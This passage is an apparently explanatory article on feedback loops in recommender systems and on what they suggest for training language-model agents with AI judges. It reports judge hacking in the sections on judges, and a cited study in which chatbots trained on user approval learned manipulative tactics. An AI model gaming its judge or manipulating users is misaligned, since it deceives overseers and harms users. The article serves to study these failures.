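# Degenerate feedback loops in recommender systems and their lessons for training agents with language-model judges

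## How recommenders and judge-trained agents learn from feedback they have shaped

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large collection to show a particular user. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, give the Facebook News Feed, the Twitter timeline, Google News and the YouTube homepage as examples. For most of these systems, the platform records what users click, watch or buy, and engineers retrain the system on those records. But users can only click on what the system has shown them, so each version learns from data that earlier versions helped to produce. A feedback loop is a cycle like this one, in which a system's outputs shape the data or scores it learns from next.

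Developers now train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with some of the same circularity. The model writes several answers to a request, another language model (the judge) scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The altered model then writes the next batch of answers. "Agent" here means any language model trained this way, whether it answers in a single reply or works through a long task with tools.

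Recommender researchers have studied this problem for much longer than researchers who train agents with language-model judges. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong et al., 2020) covers more than 180 papers on distortions in recommender data and ways to correct them. How much of that work applies to agents and judges depends on how the two systems work.

### One turn of the recommendation cycle

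The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) divides the job of choosing what to show a user, such as on a video site's home page, into four stages. The platform first removes items that break its rules. It then narrows the remaining items, which can number in the billions, to a set of candidates in a quick pass that takes little compute. Next, a ranking model scores the value of showing each candidate to this user at this moment, and the platform orders the candidates by score. Finally, the platform rearranges the list for other purposes, such as avoiding a run of videos from the same source.

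The ranking number usually comes from predicted engagement. Engagement is recorded behaviour, such as clicks, viewing time or likes, that stands in for what users value. X, formerly Twitter, published the code of its "For You" feed in January 2026, and the feed works along these lines. As the marketing news site PPC Land reported, the system predicts the probability of several kinds of engagement with a post and combines them in a weighted sum, roughly

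$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\, p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of engagement of type $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. Signs that a user would reject the post carry negative weights. The documentation omits the values of the weights, so an outsider can see the form of the score without knowing how much X counts one kind of engagement against another.

The recommender's policy is the whole procedure that turns the pool of items into the finished list. An item's propensity is the probability that the policy shows it. The user sees the list, clicks one video, watches half of it and ignores the others. The platform logs all this, engineers retrain the model on the log, and the retrained model builds the list for the next visit. Chen and colleagues draw this cycle as three arrows, from users to data, from data to model and from model back to users.

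The difficulty lies in the log. Ideally the model would make small errors across every pairing of a user with an item, including all the pairings that have never happened. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, that means a low value of

$$L(f) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}||\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{u,i} \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(f(u,i),\, r_{ui})\big],$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ and $\mathcal{I}$ are the sets of users and items, $f(u,i)$ is the model's prediction for user $u$ and item $i$, $r_{ui}$ is how the user would in fact respond, and $\delta$ is the size of the error. Engineers can't compute this. They minimise the average error over the pairs in the log instead. The two averages would agree, given enough data, if the logged pairs were a random sample of all pairs, but the previous policy chose most of what users had a chance to respond to. A bigger log collected in the same way does not close the gap.

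An error can survive retraining even when every click in the log is genuine. Suppose a user would click on cookery videos and astronomy videos equally often, 30% of the time. The first model estimates 30% for cookery and 20% for astronomy, and the page has room for one video, so the user always sees cookery. After 1,000 visits, the log holds about 300 clicks on cookery, which confirm that estimate, but no data that could correct the estimate for astronomy. *DPR* (2023), a paper on bias in these loops, describes the general pattern: items that are more likely to be shown collect more interactions, and a model trained on those interactions treats them as a sign of liking and keeps recommending the same items.

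A missing click is also ambiguous. A user who never clicked on an astronomy video may dislike astronomy or may never have been shown one, a problem that *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) calls exposure bias. Users also select which items they rate. Chen and colleagues describe a survey that asked people to rate randomly selected items and compared the results with ratings of items they had chosen themselves. When people chose, they tended to rate things they liked and things they found especially good or bad. A recommender's log mixes these habits with the effects of past recommendations, a mixture called algorithmic confounding.

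### One training step with a judge

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number called the reward, and an update then makes highly rewarded behaviour more probable. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. When a judge supplies the reward, it does so by scoring the output.

A common method for the update is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used it with language-model judges, and their set-up makes a good worked case. A step starts with a prompt, say a request for a short story. The current policy writes eight answers, with enough randomness in the sampling that they differ. The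 judge reads the request and an answer and gives the answer a score between 0 and 9. GRPO then converts each score $r_i$ into an advantage, which says how the answer did compared with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}.$$

If the scores are 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8, the mean is 6.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. The best story gets an advantage of about +1.7, the worst gets about −1.7, and the others get about +0.6 or −0.6. The update raises the probability of the words in the stories with positive advantages and lowers it for the words in the other stories.

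GRPO also limits how far a single update can profitably move any one probability, and it has an optional penalty for diverging from a reference copy of the model. *DeepSeekMath* applied the penalty and sampled 64 answers per question. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out by default because they had not seen it improve results, and they trained for up to 1,200 steps.

An answer's advantage depends on how its score compares with those of the other answers to the same prompt, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). If a judge scores every answer two points too high, the error does no harm, because subtracting the group's mean score removes it. Errors matter when they favour one answer over another to the same prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation can make even small errors matter a lot, because eight scores between 6.4 and 6.6 can change the policy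 about as much as eight scores spread from 2 to 9. Scores that close together do occur. Liu and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, so that the reward would distinguish more finely between answers.

As with the unseen astronomy videos, an answer that the policy never writes never gets a score.

### Why use a judge, and which kind

Some tasks don't need a judge because a program can run the tests on a piece of code or compare a number with the answer key. Other tasks have no such check. In announcing its Kimi K2 model, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI gave mathematics and competition programming as examples of the first kind and writing a research report as an example of the second. The older solution for the second kind was to have people compare outputs and train a reward model to predict their preferences, which takes a great deal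 of human labour.

A judge can be very cheap by comparison. In a demonstration in *Autorubric* (2026), a small language model was trained to follow complicated instructions while Google's Gemini 3 Flash graded its answers, using about seven yes-or-no criteria that experts had written for each prompt. The judging cost about $12 for 50 training steps, or roughly a tenth of a cent per answer, with 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. Judges that reason at length before scoring cost far more. Liu and colleagues used as many machines for theirs as for the training itself.

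A list of criteria like the one in *Autorubric* is a rubric, which *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines as a structured set of evaluation criteria for a particular prompt, such as factual correctness, tone or presentation. A rubric describes a good answer but usually doesn't contain one. A reference-free judge is given the task and the agent's answer, but no known correct answer. When a task has objectively right and wrong answers, the judge's false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. It is less clear what this rate would mean for a short story.

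Judges can also be fixed or adaptive. A fixed judge stays the same while the agent trains. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained their judges beforehand and did not update them afterward. With an adaptive judge, developers update the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the rubric or the prompt during the agent's training, because the agent's outputs drift away from those the judge learned on. *DeepSeekMath* raised the concern that an old reward model might no longer be adequate for supervising the current policy, and tried retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, with 10% older data mixed in.

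Large developers have since made the agent its own judge. In *Kimi K2* (2025), the model ranks its own answers to open-ended requests by comparing them in pairs against several rubrics, including some meant to prevent it from gaming the reward. Its outputs on checkable tasks are used to keep updating the judge, in the hope that better judgement on mathematics and code will carry over to essays. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) similarly uses one network to produce answers to hard-to-check tasks and score them against rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves both skills jointly, with only a small set of human annotations. The developers credit this with "highly robust scoring", but any update to the agent also updates its judge, even if nobody intended to change the judge.

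### What the system measures, what it induces and what people want

Three quantities are easy to confuse when discussing recommenders and judge-trained agents. The first is what the system measures, which is clicks and viewing time for a recommender and the judge's scores for an agent. Training acts directly only on these measurements.

A system's actions also affect the feedback it learns from. A recommender's choices determine what goes into the next log, and they may also change the people using it. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models this possibility mathematically. It separates the user's interest in each item, $\mu_t$, from the user's feedback, $c_t$, and the recommender's internal model, $\theta_t$. Traditional accounts of recommenders model only how feedback updates $\theta_t$. Jiang and colleagues also let the user's interest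 change, so that $\mu_{t+1}$ can depend on $\mu_t$, the feedback and what the system recommended. Under some conditions, the interest drifts arbitrarily far from where it began, which they call degeneracy. This failure differs from the one in the cookery example, where the log was lopsided but the user's tastes stayed the same. Here, even if the recommender predicted the user's interests perfectly, it would still have partly caused them. Similarly, an agent's outputs determine which answers receive scores, and if the judge is adaptive, they may also shape the judge.

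Then there is what people want, which neither system records. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that less variety may be more engaging in the short term and still make the platform worse for the user over time. For language models, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write $r^*$ for the objective that developers care about and $\tilde r$ for the reward they can compute, and define the gap between them as

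$$\Delta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$$

for a prompt $x$ and an output $y$. With a language model as judge, they add, the target is one model's approximation of human values, and the agent's reward inherits that model's blind spots. If $\Delta$ were the same for every answer to a prompt, GRPO would cancel it. Where it varies, the agent can gain by moving towards answers that the judge overrates. Learning to raise the judge's score without improving what the score was meant to measure is judge hacking.

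Scores alone can't show whether this is happening. In the *Autorubric* run, the average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. Such a rise could come from better answers, answers better suited to the judge, or both. Testing the agent on new prompts guards against memorisation, but it can't expose a mistake in the judge if the same judge scores the answers. That requires an anchor, which is a measure of correctness or human approval that is never used as a training signal or shown to the judge.

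There is a decent case for using the record of recommender systems to predict what will happen to agents that learn from judges, since both systems get feedback only on what their own policy puts forward and both optimize a proxy for what people want. But a recommender's users are people, whose tastes may shift with what they watch, whereas a fixed judge's standards cannot shift toward the agent's style. An adaptive judge can change when developers retrain it, but those changes need not resemble the way a person's interests develop.

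It is also unclear whether the remedies for recommenders would work for judge-trained agents. Recommender researchers have tried exploration, which deliberately shows some items the current policy would pass over, and counterfactual evaluation, which estimates how a policy would have done from data gathered under a different one. Outsiders have also audited platforms using evidence the platforms did not select. Showing an occasional astronomy video would be enough to correct the cookery-heavy log. It is less clear that exploration would help an agent whose judge has a mistaken preference, because the same judge would score the wider range of answers.

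## How a user's interests can drift without limit

Jiang and colleagues at DeepMind model a user whose tastes can change, unlike those of the user in the cookery example. Each recommendation changes the user's interest a little, the new interest affects the next click, and the recommender learns from that click. They ask when this process settles down and when it continues forever.

They also distinguished echo chambers from filter bubbles, terms that people often use interchangeably. They defined an echo chamber as a change in the user, in which repeated exposure to an item or category of items strengthens the user's liking or dislike of it. A filter bubble is a limit on what the recommender shows. A user who sees only cookery videos, and likes them exactly as much as before, is in a filter bubble but not an echo chamber.

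Few researchers keep the terms that far apart. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covered 129 studies and used "echo chamber" for both ideas. Whether a study found echo chambers depended a good deal on how they were measured. Studies of how like-minded users cluster and computational analyses of social media often found them, while surveys and studies of people's wider media diet tended not to. Some of that disagreement may come from measuring different things, since evidence about what people saw doesn't show how their interests changed.

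### One item, shown again and again

In the model, a user's interest in item $a$ at step $t$ is a number $\mu_t(a)$, which is large and positive for something the user loves and negative for something the user dislikes. At each step the recommender shows a few items. The user considers each one separately and clicks with probability

$$\phi(\mu) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu}}.$$

An interest of 0 gives a 50% chance of a click, an interest of 1 gives 73%, and an interest of 3 gives 95%. In the version that Jiang and colleagues simulated, interest then moves by a fixed step $\delta(a)$, which can differ between items:

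$$\mu_{t+1}(a) = \begin{cases}\mu_t(a) + \delta(a) & \text{if the user clicks,}\\ \mu_t(a) - \delta(a) & \text{if the user does not.}\end{cases}$$

Interest in items that the recommender leaves out does not change.

Suppose the step is 0.01. The average change from one showing is then $0.01\,\phi(\mu) - 0.01\,(1-\phi(\mu))$. This is zero at an interest of 0, about 0.0046 at 1, and about 0.0091 at 3, close to the maximum of 0.01. So the stronger the user's interest, the faster it grows. Going from 1 to 3 takes about 280 showings on average. After that, the user clicks nearly every time, and interest rises by almost 0.01 per showing, without limit. Interest that starts below 0 tends to fall without limit in the same way, as long as the recommender keeps showing the item.

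Zero is an unstable balance point. A user who starts there is equally likely to end up with limitless liking or limitless dislike, depending mostly on how the early clicks happen to fall. A user who starts at 0.2, where the chance of a click is only 55%, has about a 98% chance of ending up on the side of liking.

### Weak and strong degeneracy

To say exactly what "without limit" means, Jiang and colleagues measured how far all of a user's interests have moved from where they began. They took the change in interest for each item, squared it, added up the squares and took the square root, which gives the distance $\lVert \mu_t - \mu_0 \rVert_2$. The user's interests are weakly degenerate if, with probability 1,

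$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} \lVert \mu_t - \mu_0 \rVert_2 = \infty,$$

and strongly degenerate if, with probability 1,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \lVert \mu_t - \mu_0 \rVert_2 = \infty.$$

Under both weak and strong degeneracy, the distance eventually exceeds any given bound. Under weak degeneracy it may fall back below that bound repeatedly, whereas under strong degeneracy it eventually stays above it.

The two main theorems concern a single item that the recommender shows at every step. They apply to many more rules than the one above, because the change in interest can be almost any random function of the current interest.

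Theorem 1 gives conditions for weak degeneracy. There must be some threshold such that a user at or above it always has some chance of moving up, and a user at or below it always has some chance of moving down. A continuity condition also ensures that these chances don't shrink to nothing within a bounded range. The theorem holds because, from anywhere in a bounded range of interest, a long enough run of outward moves would carry the user out, and such a run has at least some fixed positive probability. The user gets endlessly many chances at such a run, so the probability of staying in the range forever is zero.

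Theorem 2 gives stricter conditions for strong degeneracy. No single change in interest can exceed some fixed size. The *average* change must be upward by at least some fixed amount $\epsilon$ once interest is high enough, and downward by at least $\epsilon$ once it is low enough. Interest then goes to plus or minus infinity with probability 1, because the steady outward push eventually outweighs the noise. A step of 0.01 meets the condition on the average change, because the average outward push is at least 0.0046 whenever interest is above 1 or below -1.

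Jiang and colleagues call these conditions very mild and conclude that, where they hold, the only way to avoid degeneracy is to show each item a finite number of times. "Mild" is fair for Theorem 1, but the theorem is correspondingly weak. It applies even to a user who decides whether to click by tossing a coin. That user's interest has no tendency to rise or fall and returns to its starting point infinitely often, but the theorem still applies because there is no limit to how far the interest wanders.

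### Steps that point back to the middle

A harder case in the simulation is an item with a negative step, for which a click *lowers* interest and a showing without a click raises it. Jiang and colleagues drew each item's step at random from between −0.01 and 0.01, so about half were negative. Real users might respond this way. For example, someone who has just watched a video on how to fix a dripping tap may have less interest in another.

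But when the step is negative, the average change in interest is always towards zero, which is the opposite of what Theorem 2 requires. With a step of −0.01, the average change is about −0.0046 at an interest of 1, −0.0091 at 3, and +0.0046 at −1. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless state that, by Theorem 2, interest goes to plus or minus infinity "for every item". This is true only of the items with positive steps.

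Theorem 1 does still apply to the negative steps. However high the interest, there is always some chance that the user fails to click, which moves it higher still. So these items are weakly degenerate, and interest in them will eventually pass any bound. How long would that take? If a user starts at 0 and the step is −0.01, the long-run share of time that interest spends at a value $\mu$ is proportional to

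$$e^{-50\mu^2}\cosh(\mu/2).$$

The user's interest very nearly follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. It stays within 0.2 of zero about 95% of the time and reaches 1 roughly once every $10^{23}$ steps, which at one showing a second is more than 200,000 times the age of the universe.

Weak degeneracy therefore covers systems that nobody would call runaway, including ones in which interests keep returning to the middle. A proof that a recommender makes interests weakly degenerate is not much cause for alarm until someone also works out the direction and strength of the average push on those interests.

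The slip doesn't undo the main simulation results, because a recommender that favours high interest tends to weed out the items with negative steps. When it shows one, the user clicks, interest falls and other items overtake it. The slip does affect the advice about limiting how often each item appears, since a recommender could show the negative-step items forever without causing unlimited drift in the user's interest. It would have to identify those items first, though, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that in practice it is hard to detect which items have degenerative dynamics.

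### Five recommenders and the same user

The recommender chose from 100 items and showed a simulated user five of them at each of 5,000 steps. The user's starting interests were random values between −1 and 1. Jiang and colleagues compared five ways of choosing the items and averaged the speed of drift, $\lVert \mu_t - \mu_0 \rVert_2 / t$, over 30 runs.

The user's interests drifted fastest by far under the Optimal Oracle, which is given every item's step and shows the five items with the largest. The Oracle came second. It is given the user's exact current interests and shows the five items that rank highest. Two standard learning methods followed. Thompson sampling draws a random estimate of each item's click rate and shows the items with the highest estimates, which get closer to the observed rates as evidence builds up. The upper confidence bound method, or UCB, adds a bonus for items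 it has seldom shown and tries every new item before returning to old ones. Interests drifted slowest under a recommender that picked five items at random.

Under all of them except random choice, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items with strong positive reinforcement. Here the filter bubble and the echo chamber formed together, but the cookery example shows that exposure can narrow while tastes stay fixed.

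If this model is right, better prediction doesn't prevent degeneracy and may well speed it up. The Oracle makes no errors, so a lopsided log can't mislead it as one misled the cookery recommender. But the items it ranks highest are the ones the user is most likely to click, and in this model a click on a positive-step item increases interest, which keeps the item at the top. A less accurate recommender would sometimes show items the user feels lukewarm about, where the reinforcement is weaker on average.

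The Oracle is still slower than the Optimal Oracle because it keeps showing the items that started with high interest. An item with a step of 0.01 and a starting interest of −0.5 could move very fast, but the Oracle is unlikely to show it. Jiang and colleagues argue that the two would behave alike if the fastest-moving items always reached the top of the ranking in time, which they call the surfacing assumption. They also describe the Optimal Oracle as maximizing long-run engagement. This is harder to accept, because in their plots it drives some interests strongly upward and others strongly downward, and a user who detests an item won't click on it. The plain Oracle therefore better represents a platform that pursues clicks.

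The number of available items mattered too, in opposite directions for different recommenders. With pools of 10 to 10,000 items, a larger pool sped up drift for both oracles, which had more extreme items to choose from. It slowed drift for random choice and the two learning methods, which spread their showings more thinly. (Random noise in the Oracle's ranking can speed up the drift or slow it, depending on the amount.)

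Jiang and colleagues also let the pool of items grow, which they consider one of the two best remedies, along with continual random exploration. If new items arrive at least in proportion to time, a recommender can in principle cap the number of times it shows any one item. They tried growing the pool with the square root of time, from 100 items to 600 after 10,000 steps, and in proportion to time, to about 50,000 items over the same period. Both oracles kept degenerating at either rate. Thompson sampling stopped degenerating only at the faster rate. Random choice and UCB stopped at the slower rate, though UCB still showed a slight upward tilt.

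A claim that drift has stopped should come with a caveat about the length of the run. Under random choice with square-root growth in the pool, one of the original items gets about 128 showings in the first 10,000 steps. With a step size of 0.01, those showings would raise an interest of 1 to only about 1.7, which is easy to mistake for stability. By the millionth step, the item would have had about 1,840 showings, enough to raise the same interest past 18. Slower growth in the pool postpones the drift in this case, and a simulation of 10,000 steps is too short to distinguish postponement from prevention.

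### Does exposure reinforce interest?

All of this rests on the premise that showing people things they like makes them like those things more, which Jiang and colleagues did not test. They note that interests are hidden, so studying degeneration in practice would require a good proxy for them, and that nobody typically knows how interests change in the real world. They also assumed that interest in one item, such as astronomy, does not affect interest in another, such as physics, and that users do not influence one another, for example by recommending things to friends. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) later dropped part of this assumption by modelling several users at once.

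Their own appendix contains the opposite case. If the change in interest is a fixed linear function of current interest, with no randomness, then

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\,\mu_t + b.$$

The balance point is $-b/k$, and $k$ determines whether a user drifts away from it or settles towards it. With a balance point of 2 and $k = 0.1$, a user who starts at 2.1 moves 10% further away at every step and reaches about 13.7 after 50 steps. With $k = -0.1$, a user who starts at 5 moves to 4.7, then 4.43, and settles towards 2. The same settling happens for any $k$ between −2 and 0, no matter how the recommender chooses items. Bounded noise wouldn't change this much, since a user far enough above the balance point would have no chance of moving up and Theorem 1 would not apply. Both outcomes are mathematically possible, and we would need evidence about people to know which is more common.

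Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, went to experimental psychology for that evidence. They built models of three well-known effects:

- **Mere exposure:** people come to like what they see often. In the model, a user's preferences move a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever the recommender shows.
- **Hedonic adaptation:** feelings return to a baseline after a change. Preferences move a fixed fraction of the way back to that baseline, whatever the recommender shows.
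- **Operant conditioning:** people go back to what turned out better than expected and avoid what turned out worse.

They proved that preferences stay bounded under any of these effects, or any mixture of them, for every possible sequence of recommendations. They also criticized models that predict unbounded interest in one type of content as implausible. This criticism applies directly to the DeepMind model, but Jiang and colleagues partly answer it by showing that their results carry over to a bounded scale, where degeneracy means getting ever closer to one end without settling before it. For instance, a click probability can't exceed 100%, but it can keep getting closer.

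The unbounded-distance definition of degeneracy errs in both directions as a test for the outcome people worry about. It excludes the bounded models, where a user's tastes can still collapse onto a single item. For one item shown repeatedly, mere exposure is a case of $k$ between −2 and 0, with the item as the balance point. If each showing closes a tenth of the gap between the user's preferences and the item, 20 showings close about 88% of it. In simulations by Curmei and colleagues, a recommender that always picked the highest-scoring item drew the user's preferences all the way to one item. The definition also counts the negative-step items as weakly degenerate, although interest in them hardly moves.

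In the laboratory results that Curmei and colleagues gathered, repeated or longer exposure also raised liking in some cases and lowered it in others. In one experiment, each extra viewing of a made-up product's picture raised its rating by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but only by 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. By contrast, listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between the ten-second and one-minute marks, and people who looked at paintings three times for 15 seconds liked them about 12 points less by the end. The results show that both reinforcement and boredom are real, but the exposures lasted seconds or minutes, so they don't show which effect is stronger over months on a platform.

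*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) cites evidence that people quickly get bored with recommendations that are all alike. Users may also deliberately resist having their tastes changed. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations for this reason, and cites surveys in which users report choosing strategically what to consume. In that model, hedonic adaptation brings users back towards their original opinions when they consume less of what the platform suggests.

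*Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems* (Ge, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct test on a real platform. It takes its definition of an echo chamber from Jiang and colleagues and uses records from early 2019 from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. It compares followers, who clicked on something in at least 80% of the pages of recommendations they saw, with ignorers, who did so in at most 20%. Ge and colleagues grouped users by the products they clicked and checked how well the grouping held up about three months later. It weakened for both followers and ignorers, as one would expect with sales and new products, but slightly less for followers. A standard score for how tight the groups were fell by 48.4 points for followers and 51.0 for ignorers. A separate measure of similarity between the old and new groupings was 0.099 for followers and 0.077 for ignorers.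 For purchases, only the first measure showed a gap.

So followers' interests were a little more stable, at least in what they clicked. This doesn't show that recommendations strengthened those interests, because nobody assigned people to follow or ignore recommendations, and people with steady tastes may find them more useful. The evidence makes some reinforcement plausible. But even if the recommender did cause the difference, tastes that change slightly less than other people's give no real support to the idea that tastes drift without limit.

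### Estimating the shift before deployment

A platform could try to predict how each new recommender will change its users' interests. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this. An induced preference shift is a change in users' preferences that a particular recommender causes. The paper's main concern is recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over many visits. Such a system can increase engagement by moving users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, whereas drift in the DeepMind simulation was a side effect of optimizing for the next click.

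The method first trains a neural network on past recommendations and choices to infer how users' preferences change. The network then predicts how the same users' preferences would change under a recommender that the platform has not yet released. To judge whether a predicted shift is worrying, Carroll and colleagues compare it with "safe" alternatives, such as no change, or the change that would occur if users saw random recommendations. They call the changes under random recommendations natural preference shifts and treat them as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

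They also built these comparisons into training. When a user picks an item, the penalized recommender gets credit based equally on the user's current tastes, their starting tastes and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. In their simulation, where the users' true preferences were available for scoring, the results were as follows (the sums differ slightly because of rounding).

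| Recommender | Current tastes (engagement) | Starting tastes | Tastes under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Next choice only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized long-term recommender got the most engagement by shifting users toward tastes that made its recommendations look good. Judged by the users' original tastes, those recommendations had slightly negative value. The penalty prevented most of this shift but reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalized system has the highest sum, as expected, because it was trained to maximize that sum. The more informative result is that the engagement column tracks the other two poorly.

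In practice a platform would have to rely on the network's estimates. When Carroll and colleagues did so for both training and scoring, the estimates still ranked the penalized and unpenalized systems correctly. But they overestimated the unpenalized system, the one the method was supposed to flag, the most, giving it 7.17 when its true score was 3.36. Carroll and colleagues also ran all of their experiments in a simulation they had designed so that manipulation would be rewarded. Curmei and colleagues objected that the simulated users were based on a theory of preference change from economics, with no discussion of whether it applies to people using recommenders.

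The random baseline has a further problem if the DeepMind model is roughly right. In that model, random recommendations also make interests drift without limit, only more slowly. The "natural" shift measured with random recommendations would then include the kind of drift that the comparison is meant to detect.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024), by three of the same researchers and others, takes up the question in a more general setting. In one example, a system can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Showing him the first conspiracy video scores −100, because he dislikes it. Each one after that scores +100, because he now approves. Over three or more steps, a system that adds up Bob's approval at each moment scores highest by converting him. Shortening the horizon removes this incentive but can create others, such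 as an incentive to show clickbait, which scores well immediately but reduces trust later.

A comparison of eight rules for deciding which version of a person's preferences should count found that each either left room for harmful influence or was so cautious that in many cases the best action was to do nothing. One of them, the natural-shifts rule from 2022, judges outcomes by the preferences a person would have had without the system. This rule can still reward unwanted influence. For example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. Without the system, he would go on longing and never act. The rule therefore counts pushing him into poetry as a success, even though it leaves him miserable. It also gives no credit for changes that improve on what people would have come to want by themselves.

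The worry about induced shifts now extends to chatbots that learn from their users' approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found in simulated experiments that language models trained on feedback such as a thumbs-up learned manipulative ways to get it. Standard evaluations may fail to detect this behavior.

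## How choices narrow when tastes do not change

In the DeepMind model, interests drift because each recommendation changes the user a little. A recommender can also narrow what people choose without changing their tastes. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this second case in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They studied algorithmic confounding, the mixing of users' own tastes with the effects of past recommendations. A click on the astronomy video at the top of the page may reflect a love of astronomy, the video's position, or both. A model that treats the click as evidence of taste alone will overrate whatever it has already placed at the top.

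### Fixed tastes and a ranked list

In the simulation, user $u$ gets a fixed amount of value, or utility, from item $i$:

$$V_{ui} = P_{ui} + Q_{ui}.$$

The user can foresee $P_{ui}$ before choosing but not $Q_{ui}$, and the platform knows neither. At each step the user takes the one item that maximizes

$$n_i^{-0.8}\, P_{ui},$$

where $n_i$ is the item's place in the recommended list. Nobody takes the same item twice. The first factor stands for the well-known tendency to click near the top. It divides the appeal of the second item by about 1.7 and that of the tenth by about 6.3, so the tenth item has to promise more than six times as much as the first to win.

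On average, users can foresee 98% of an item's utility, and that share hardly varies between items. They therefore know almost exactly which items they would enjoy most. When they choose something worse, it is nearly always because of the order of the list.

Chaney and her co-authors compared six ways of ordering the list. Popularity ranks items by how many people have chosen them. Content filtering matches an item's attributes to the user's profile. Matrix factorization infers a few hidden traits of users and items from past choices, and social filtering favours what a user's connections have chosen. The last two, used as benchmarks, are a random order and an "ideal" recommender that ranks items by their true utility.

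They also compared one turn of the feedback loop with many. Under single training, 100 users chose from randomly ordered new items for 50 steps, the recommender trained once on those choices, and the users then chose for another 50 steps. Under repeated training, the random phase lasted 10 steps, and the recommender retrained on all the data so far at each of the remaining 90 steps.

Both designs add up to 100 steps, but the paper gives the length of a run as 1,000 steps. The correct number is almost certainly 100. Ten new items arrive at each step, so 100 steps produce 1,000 items, and the two numbers may have been swapped. In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation from the published description with 100 steps and 1,000 items, and got qualitatively similar results.

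### More alike, and no better off

Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users' choices are with the Jaccard index, the number of items both users have taken divided by the number that at least one of them has taken. If two users have each taken 50 items and have 10 in common, the index is 10/90, or about 0.11. They paired each user with the one the recommender represented as most similar and calculated the pair's index. They then subtracted the index the same pair would have had under ideal recommendations, because people with similar tastes should often choose the same things.

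After a single training, users' choices overlapped slightly more than under the ideal recommender, then returned to the ideal level. Under repeated training, every recommender except the random one pushed the overlap above the ideal, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in utility. An item near the top of the list attracts some users who would have preferred something further down. The retrained model treats their choices as evidence that they like the item and moves it up for similar users, who then choose it for the same reason.

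For every recommender, the users who got the least utility relative to the ideal tended to be those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's. Chaney and her co-authors suggest that people with unusual tastes may be worst affected, because a model with only a few hidden traits describes them badly and so recommends items better suited to somebody else.

They conclude that the loop leads users to consume "a more narrow range of items". This is true of the users as a group, because their choices become more similar to one another's in the simulation. Each user still consumes 100 different items, whichever recommender is running.

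Even the finding about similarity depends partly on how the code pairs users. When Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) replicated the study in *Simulation as Experiment*, they at first paired users by their true tastes instead of the recommender's estimates of those tastes. With that change, matrix factorization and content filtering made users *less* alike than the ideal recommender did. Both ways of pairing are reasonable, as they say, but the original is biased toward finding similarity because it pairs users whose estimated tastes are alike, and the recommender will show such users similar lists.

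In the original paper, Chaney and her co-authors also compared users paired at random, which avoids this problem. All the recommenders except the random one still produced more overlap than the ideal. Popularity produced the most, followed by matrix factorization and social filtering at about the same level, and then content filtering. This is better evidence that repeated retraining makes a whole population's choices more uniform than their tastes warrant, at least for users as sensitive to rank as these.

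### Two simulated years of shopping and listening

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) trained eight recommenders on the early months of two real datasets. One covers purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers across 1,448 items, which seem to be kinds of product such as coffee. The other covers listening by 366 users of the music site Last.fm across 9,254 artists. The researchers then simulated 24 more months, retraining the recommenders at the end of each month. The simulated users bought or played as many items each day as the real ones had.

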